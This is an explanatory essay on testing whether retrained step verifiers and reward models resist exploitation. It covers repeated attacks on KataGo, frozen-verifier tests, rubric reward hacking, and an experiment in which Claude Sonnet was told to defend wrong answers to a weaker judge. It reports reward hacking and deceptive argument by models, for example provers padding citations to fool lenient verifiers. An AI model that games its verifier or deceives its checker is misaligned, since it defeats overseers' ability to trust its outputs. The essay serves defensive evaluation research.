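The longest experiments on repeatedly attacking and repairing a trained system come from the board game Go. They are useful here because the rules decide who won, so the labels are exact. The experiments attacked KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, which plays far better than any human. In 2023 Wang and colleagues published an attack that beat it in 97% of games. Amateurs can beat their attacking program, but it gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captures it, because KataGo doesn't detect that the ring is in danger.

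From December 2022, KataGo's developer included positions from this attack in its training. The repaired versions defended well against the original attacker, so researchers trained new attackers. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports the results in the table. All of these attackers capture rings. KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move.

| KataGo version | Repair so far | Win rate of the attacker trained against it | Attacker's training compute, as a share of KataGo's |
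|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 75% | 9% |

The repair stopped each known attack. After the developer added positions from the December 2023 attacker, its win rate fell from 65% to 3%. But the next attacker, trained from an earlier one, took only 293 days of computing on one V100, an older Nvidia chip, and won 56% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also found a different exploit, in which an attacker got the December 2023 version to give away two stones for no reason. That attacker won 91% of its games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. The developer's next repair cut its win rate to zero.

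Attack data in these repairs amounted to at most a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's training games. Tseng and colleagues therefore ran a more intensive loop of their own for nine rounds. In each round, they trained the defending player until it stopped improving, with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then trained the attacker against the new defender.

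The loop did not go round in circles. Given a modest amount of search, each defender beat the attacker it had trained against and usually all the earlier ones. Part of the reason is that its training data still included games from every previous round, which the researchers had not planned. Each new attacker also tended to beat the older defenders. But the final defender still lost to attackers that it had not trained against:

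| Opponent of the final defender | Positions the defender examined per move | Opponent's win rate | Opponent's training compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last attacker in the loop | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Last attacker in the loop | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Fresh attacker, started before it had learned the ring attack | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| The same fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
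| Fresh attacker, started from the original one | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| KataGo of June 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 66% | 77% |

The retraining did make the player harder to exploit. The fresh attackers did poorly when the player searched more, whereas the original attack had quickly carried over to heavier search. But the retraining also made the player weaker overall, and it now lost two thirds of its games to the unrepaired KataGo it had started from. A step verifier that changed in a similar way would become less accurate on ordinary arguments.

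Three of the nine attackers, in rounds 5, 6 and 8, did badly against the defenders they trained to beat. A developer who had stopped there could have concluded that the loop had succeeded. The last attacker, which trained for longer, then beat all of the defenders from those rounds, so the researchers think the earlier attackers had got stuck. Attacking took 18 times as much compute as defending, which limits how many rounds are practical.

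Every attacker in the loop captured rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside them. These differences are subtle to people and don't affect how hard the attacks are to defend against, but the defenders did not carry what they had learned from one variation to the next. In effect, they had to learn many exploits instead of one. Changing the type of neural network did not remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues trained a player based on a transformer, the design behind most language models, and it lost 78% of games to a ring attacker trained against it.

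### How far is Go a guide to checking arguments?

The Go experiments show that repeated attack and retraining can keep producing new exploits even when the labels are perfect and the system is far better than people at its task. With written arguments, mislabelled steps would add to the problem, and an attacker would have more to try because there are more ways to write an invalid step than there are legal moves in Go.

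A step verifier also has an advantage over a Go player because it can reject any step it is unsure of, though it will then reject more valid steps. A Go player has to move even when it cannot judge the position. In the Go experiments, the equivalent was to let the player search for longer, which helped much more against some attackers than against others.

Language models may also generalise better from each repair than Go networks do. Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily teach novices to defend against the ring attack, but KataGo cannot read an explanation. A verifier built from a language model can, and it has probably seen many descriptions of common fallacies before any retraining. It is an open question whether this lets it learn as a single lesson that "if A then B" does not imply "if B then A", where a Go network would need many lessons.

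Kirchner and colleagues' experiment leaves open whether the process stalls or goes round in circles, because the fresh attackers that its verifiers withstood started from the same weights each time. The most successful Go attackers instead built on earlier ones, and the attacker that won after nine rounds was trained with a quarter of the compute that went into the defender.

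## How can one test whether a retrained verifier is sound?

No test can prove that a verifier for ordinary prose is sound, because an attacker that finds no exploit may have searched badly. Tests can still measure how hard exploits are to find and whether they get harder from one round to the next. The basic method is to stop training the verifier and let a new attacker with more resources search for invalid steps that the verifier accepts.

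### Why past attacks are a poor test

Developers can most easily measure how many past attacks the new verifier rejects, but they trained it on those attacks, so a high score mostly shows that the training worked. Setting some attacks aside for testing only partly solves this, because many of them will be near-copies of the training examples. In Go, AIs repaired to withstand a known attacker still lost to the next one.

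Testing a verifier on a fixed set of attacks also measures its average error rate, which can be low even if there is an exploit that a prover could use in every argument.

Accuracy during joint training is misleading too. Anil and colleagues warned in 2021 that a verifier can score well by detecting the prover's "tell", a feature of its messages that happens to accompany wrong answers. Such a verifier isn't checking the proof and will fail against a prover without the tell. Kirchner and colleagues' verifiers seem to have done something like this when they learned to recognise the sneaky prover's style.

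### Freezing the verifier

To rule this out, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and tested it against a much stronger prover. In one version they kept training the prover, and in the other they optimised its messages directly, as in the plus-sign result above. Either attack can drop the tell, and the frozen verifier can't learn a new one.

They ran both tests on their two toy tasks, the single bit and the plus sign. For comparison, they also tested verifiers that had trained with a cooperative prover, one that always argued for the right answer. Every verifier accepted all the cases where "yes" was correct. This table shows the share of the other cases, where the right answer was "no", that each verifier rejected:

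| Task and attack on the frozen verifier | Trained in the prover-verifier game | Trained with a cooperative prover |
|---|---|---|
| Single bit, prover trained further | 100% | 0% |
| Single bit, messages optimised directly | 100% | 0% |
| Plus sign, prover trained further | 100% | 0% |
| Plus sign, messages optimised directly | 99% | 0% |

The paper calls these figures "specificity" in its captions and "precision" in its column headings. Only specificity, the share of "no" cases that the verifier gets right, fits the numbers. A verifier that accepts every true case makes some correct acceptances, so its precision cannot be zero.

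The cooperative verifiers had learned to accept whatever the prover sent, and their training had not penalised this. Their failure shows that the test can detect a bad verifier, which makes the other verifiers' success stronger evidence that they are sound.

Anil and colleagues add that the verifier may still accept some incorrect proofs that are difficult to find. That matters less in the toy tasks than it would elsewhere. A researcher could try all 16 of the prover's possible messages in the single-bit task, but could not try every way of writing an invalid step.

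### Which attacks, and how strong?

A verifier can resist one kind of attack and fail against another. *Reward Under Attack* searched for strings of 100 tokens (words or fragments of words) that would raise a process reward model's score for flawed solutions. The average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95 on a small model, Skywork-1.5B, but fell from 0.66 to 0.44 on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Provers trained on the Qwen model's score still exploited it, using the minimal solutions described earlier, so a developer who ran only the token search would have wrongly judged that model robust.

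A plausible reason is that the Qwen model scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step. An inserted string may raise one step's score, but it can't hide a bad step elsewhere, whereas a prover that writes the whole solution can leave out anything that might score badly.

The survey *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment close to the test a retrained step verifier needs. Researchers fine-tuned language-model judges on short strings that had fooled them. When they then trained provers against these judges, false acceptances per run fell from an average of 655 to 42, and the fine-tuning prevented all eight of the collapses that had occurred before. But a fresh search still found strings that the hardened judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time, so the fine-tuning had not removed the weakness.

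The amount of search matters as well as the kind. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) used a learned verifier to pick the best of N computer programs and measured the real quality of its picks. Quality rose until N reached about 512, then fell, ending at 0.104. Picking by running the programs, an exact check, raised quality steadily from 0.079 to 0.831 at N = 2,048. A test that stopped at 512 candidates would have shown only improvement, so developers should report how false acceptances change as the search gets longer.

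The paper also tried a small retraining loop. Each round ran the 32 programs that the verifier scored highest out of 512 and added the results to the verifier's training data. The gap between the verifier's scores and real quality shrank by only 26%, from 0.101 to 0.075.

A practical test of a retrained step verifier would therefore go roughly like this:

1. Freeze the verifier.
2. Train several fresh attackers of different kinds, some from new starting points and some from the most successful earlier attackers.
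3. Give them more computing power than any attacker had during the loop.
4. Have a judge that none of them trained against decide which accepted steps are invalid.
5. Run the same attacks, with the same budget, on the verifier from before the first round.

The last item is a control. If an attacker can't fool the original verifier either, the developers can't learn anything about the retraining from its failure to fool the retrained one.

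### What does it mean if no attack succeeds?

Suppose a fresh attacker submits 300 invalid steps and the verifier accepts none. If the verifier's true acceptance rate for this attacker's steps is p, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of no acceptances = (1 − p)³⁰⁰

This chance drops to 5% when p is about 1%, so the result gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the acceptance rate. In general, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of attacks, so a bound of 0.1% needs 3,000 attacks and a bound of 0.01% needs 30,000.

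Even if the true rate is 1%, a prover that can retry many times is likely to get an invalid step accepted. The bound also gets worse if the attempts are too similar, because 300 versions of the spoon argument are much closer to one attempt than to 300. If the judge recognises only half of the invalid steps that the verifier accepts, the bound rises from 1% to 2%.

The more serious limit is that the bound applies only to the attacker that wrote the steps. Training more attackers helps, but submitting another 30,000 steps from the same one doesn't. If ten attackers trained independently by the same recipe all fail, the 95% upper bound on the share of such attackers that would succeed is 26%. With three attackers it is 63%, and getting it below 5% takes 59, all of which must fail. Even then, an attacker trained by a different recipe could succeed. Few developers could afford to train 59 attackers,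 so the evidence about new attackers will be much weaker than the evidence about new steps from the same attacker.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) tested a verifier against a deceptive prover. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to 198 graduate-level science questions. The verifier, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could challenge the argument for up to 12 rounds and did not know about the deception. The researchers gave the prover the correct answer and told it to argue for another one. In a second condition, they also told the prover that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence.

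| Prover's instructions | Runs in which the verifier accepted the wrong answer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Defend a wrong answer | 12 of 198 (6.1%) | about 3% to 10% |
| The same, with strategic advice | 18 of 198 (9.1%) | about 6% to 14% |

The difference between the conditions could easily be chance (p = 0.31). Developers would need roughly 1,200 independent attacks on each version of a verifier to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 9% to 6%. Many tests of a single round of retraining will be too small to show whether the retraining helped.

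Zhang and colleagues rightly don't treat either rate as a bound on what other provers could achieve, because the experiment covers only two fixed strategies. Neither prover had trained against the verifier, and the verifier did worse on unintended mistakes. When Sonnet answered the same questions honestly, Haiku accepted 7 of its 47 wrong answers (15%), though these questions were probably harder on average, since Sonnet had got them wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong answers and only 25% of its right ones.

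A bound that covers every prover has to come from the check itself. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as no speaker having two sessions at once. If the verifier checks one requirement at random, a schedule with a conflict fails at least 1% of the time, whatever the prover does. But a verifier that carries out only 90% of its checks correctly needs more than 300 passed checks to get the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. Ordinary arguments rarely come with a complete list of requirements, so developers of step verifiers usually have to rely on attacks.

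### Holding out whole families of exploits

To test whether retraining generalizes, developers can leave one kind of exploit out of the training data and test the verifier on it afterwards. In the spoon example, they might retrain on steps that run a rule backwards and steps that drop a condition, but hold back every step that infers "all" from "most". If the verifier also gets better at rejecting those, the retraining has generalized to a kind of error it didn't cover. The held-out exploits should differ from the training ones in the error they make, not just in topic.

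Repeating this with a different family held out each time needs a good inventory of families. *HARVE* (2026) provides one for reward models, with 1,203 pairs of good and exploitative responses in 13 patterns. Eight reward models failed badly on particular subcategories, which an overall average could have hidden. A step verifier would need a similar list of faulty inferences.

Counting repaired families is not enough, however. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, prove that the share of exploit types that developers have repaired puts no limit on how bad the worst remaining one is. They illustrate this with a simulated grid of 576 types, whose severity ranges from 0 to 1:

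| Share of types repaired | Severity of the worst remaining type |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |

An attacker will look for the type of exploit that the developers missed. The proof also doesn't rule out repairs that make other exploits worse, so developers need to attack every family again after each round, not only the ones they just repaired.

Shihab and Afrin then attacked a real process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, by editing correct solutions so that they ended in a wrong answer but scored higher. They fine-tuned it on the successful edits and ran a new search. The share of edits that succeeded fell by between half and three quarters, but the largest gain in score from an edit fell by less than half, from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212. The model didn't get worse at choosing among ordinary solutions. The search covered only five kinds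 of edit, though, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have missed others.

### Tracking the effort of an attack

If exploits are running out, each round should need a longer attack than the last. Kirchner and colleagues measured attack length in training steps. Computing power or the number of submitted steps would also work, as long as the measure and the definition of success stay the same across rounds. If an attacker runs out of budget without succeeding, the developers learn only that success takes at least that much effort.

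A simple model shows what to look for. Suppose the verifier accepts K kinds of invalid step, all equally easy to find, and each round removes one. After t rounds, the effort needed has grown by a factor of

r = K ÷ (K − t)

With five kinds, the effort is five times as great after four rounds. With 100 kinds, it is only 11% greater after ten rounds. Turning the formula around gives an estimate of how many kinds there were to begin with:

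K = t × r ÷ (r − 1)

Real exploits aren't equally easy to find, and attackers tend to find the easy ones first. The effort needed to find an exploit then rises quickly in the early rounds, and the formula underestimates the original number of kinds. A sharp early rise is therefore weak evidence that exploits are running out, and a rise that continues for many rounds with different kinds of attackers is better evidence.

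The effort needed to fool a verifier can also rise because the attackers are weak, as happened in some of the Go rounds. Attacking each version again with the best attacker from any later round would catch some of these cases.

### Measuring false rejections at the same time

A verifier that rejects everything passes every attack, so any test of soundness needs a matching test on similar-looking valid steps. The studies in *Checking the Checkers* often combine the two error rates in a single number:

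J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts everything or rejects everything. If retraining cuts false acceptances from 5% to 1% but raises false rejections from 5% to 15%, J falls from 0.90 to 0.84, even though the verifier is harder to fool.

In theory, if the verifier's errors are random, a prover that trains on its verdicts learns at a rate proportional to J. But J gives both kinds of error the same weight. The survey cites experiments in which false acceptances did more harm than false rejections at the same value of J, and an exploit that a prover can repeat is worse than either kind of random error. Developers should therefore report the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate.

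Two verifiers from the survey have fairly close J values but very different mixtures of errors. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM wrongly accepted 2.0% of incorrect responses and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, for a J of 0.59. On another test, a language model used as a verifier wrongly accepted 33.6% and rejected 16.2%, for a J of 0.50. The first verifier would be much safer against an attacker, but it would reject an honest prover's correct work much more often.

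The difficulty of the valid steps in the test also matters. In one study that the survey cites, a verifier rejected 0.6% of the correct responses to the easiest quarter of the problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. A test that used only easy valid steps would miss most of the false rejections caused by poor retraining.

### Using stronger verifiers to count the errors

Where there is no answer key, developers can have stronger models check what the verifier accepted. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this for long answers to medical and science questions. Each question came with a list of criteria, and a verifier decided which criteria an answer met. The researchers trained a model on the resulting score. Every 25 training steps, they counted the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit but that GPT-5.4,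 Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected.

| Verifier used in training | Wrongly credited, medical | Wrongly credited, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Looking only at newly credited criteria is a useful idea for step verifiers. Most accepted steps are valid in every round, so a growing exploit can go unnoticed in the overall rate but show up clearly among the steps the verifier has only recently begun to accept.

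Mahmoud and colleagues say that the panel is not ground truth, and that their rates are lower bounds because they count a criterion only if all three judges reject it. But the rates are lower bounds only if the judges are right whenever they agree. Each judge agrees with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, and judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which nine leading models together gave about as much information as two independent ones. Some of the steady 15% to 28% under the strong verifier may therefore be panel errors. Such errors do not explain the rise under the weak verifier as easily, and the model's quality on an outside medical benchmark also peaked at step 200 and then slipped.

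The kinds of mistake the verifier made hardly changed during training. The most common, at 33%, was crediting an answer that met only part of a criterion. But the verifier stayed the same throughout, so training did not push the model toward other exploits. In a retraining loop, it would be a bad sign if the mix of mistakes changed completely after every repair.

### Can developers predict which verifiers provers will exploit?

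In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied this in a setting where they could compute the correct answers. A set of rules decides whether an AI agent may take an action, based on ten features such as the tool and the user's role. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can compute exactly which ones settled each decision. A language model with four billion parameters had to explain the decisions, and its exact score depended on citing the right features.

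The researchers built seven flawed verifiers. They tested each on prepared explanations to find its selection error, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations, and whether it tends to score too high or too low. They then trained the model against each verifier while recording the exact score. The model's score started at 0.73, and training with the exact verifier raised it to an average of 0.87.

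| Flawed verifier | Selection error | Its scores are | Exact score after training | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks whether the cited features guarantee the decision | 0.21 | Too high | 0.67 and 0.64 (two runs) | Cited more and more features |
| Checks only that no important feature is missing | 0.13 | Too high | 0.69 | Cited more and more features |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.31 | Too low | 0.64 | Got worse, with no clear exploit |
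| Checks only the decision | 0.50 | Too high | 0.71 | Got full marks at once and stopped learning |
| Confuses some similar features | 0.03 | Nearly right | 0.84 | Improved |

Selection error alone did not identify the exploitable verifiers, since the noisy verifier had a larger error than either of the two that the model exploited. The direction of the error helped identify them. In the researchers' fit, a verifier that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage per unit of selection error as one that scored too low, after adjusting for training steps that taught the model nothing. They recommend a verifier that is too strict over one that is too lenient, although the noisy verifier shows that strictness can also do harm.

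They made this fit after the first set of runs, so the better evidence comes from repeating the experiment with different software, models and settings. The verifier that the model had exploited most was again harmful in all ten repeat runs, clearly so in seven. The damage was smaller, between 0.02 and 0.10 compared with 0.22 in the original runs, and none of the explanations the researchers tested accounts for the gap. So the audit gave a useful warning about which verifiers were dangerous, but it did not predict how much damage they would do.

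One of the repeats also shows that a bad verifier can look safe when the attacker is weak. A small model that began with a score of 0.67 did almost no damage, but the same model did five times as much after extra preparation had raised its starting score to 0.76.

Like an entailment classifier, the verifier at the top of the table checks whether the cited facts guarantee a conclusion. Adding facts can never undo that guarantee, so a prover that cites everything is still writing valid steps. As with padding, the remedy is to penalize the excess citations.

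Developers can't calculate whether most prose arguments are valid. They could run a similar audit on arguments generated from formal logic, where a solver can check each step, and repeat it after every round of retraining. The audit would miss exploits that depend on the content of real arguments, so developers would still need new attackers to look for those.

### Telling convergence from one repair at a time

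No single measurement separates the two outcomes. The table assumes that developers run the same tests, with the same budgets, after every round.

| Observation | If the exploits are running out | If each repair removes only one |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh attackers with a fixed budget | Succeed less often each round | Succeed about as often as before |
| Effort needed for a successful attack | Keeps rising, for several kinds of attacker | Levels off, or rises for only one kind |
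| A family of exploits left out of training | The verifier gets better at rejecting it | The verifier accepts it as often as before |
| Kinds of exploit that still work | Fewer each round | New kinds replace the old ones |
| Similar-looking valid steps | The verifier still accepts them | The verifier rejects more of them after each repair |
| A much stronger attacker, used at the end | Also needs far more effort than it did against the first verifier | Soon finds a new exploit |
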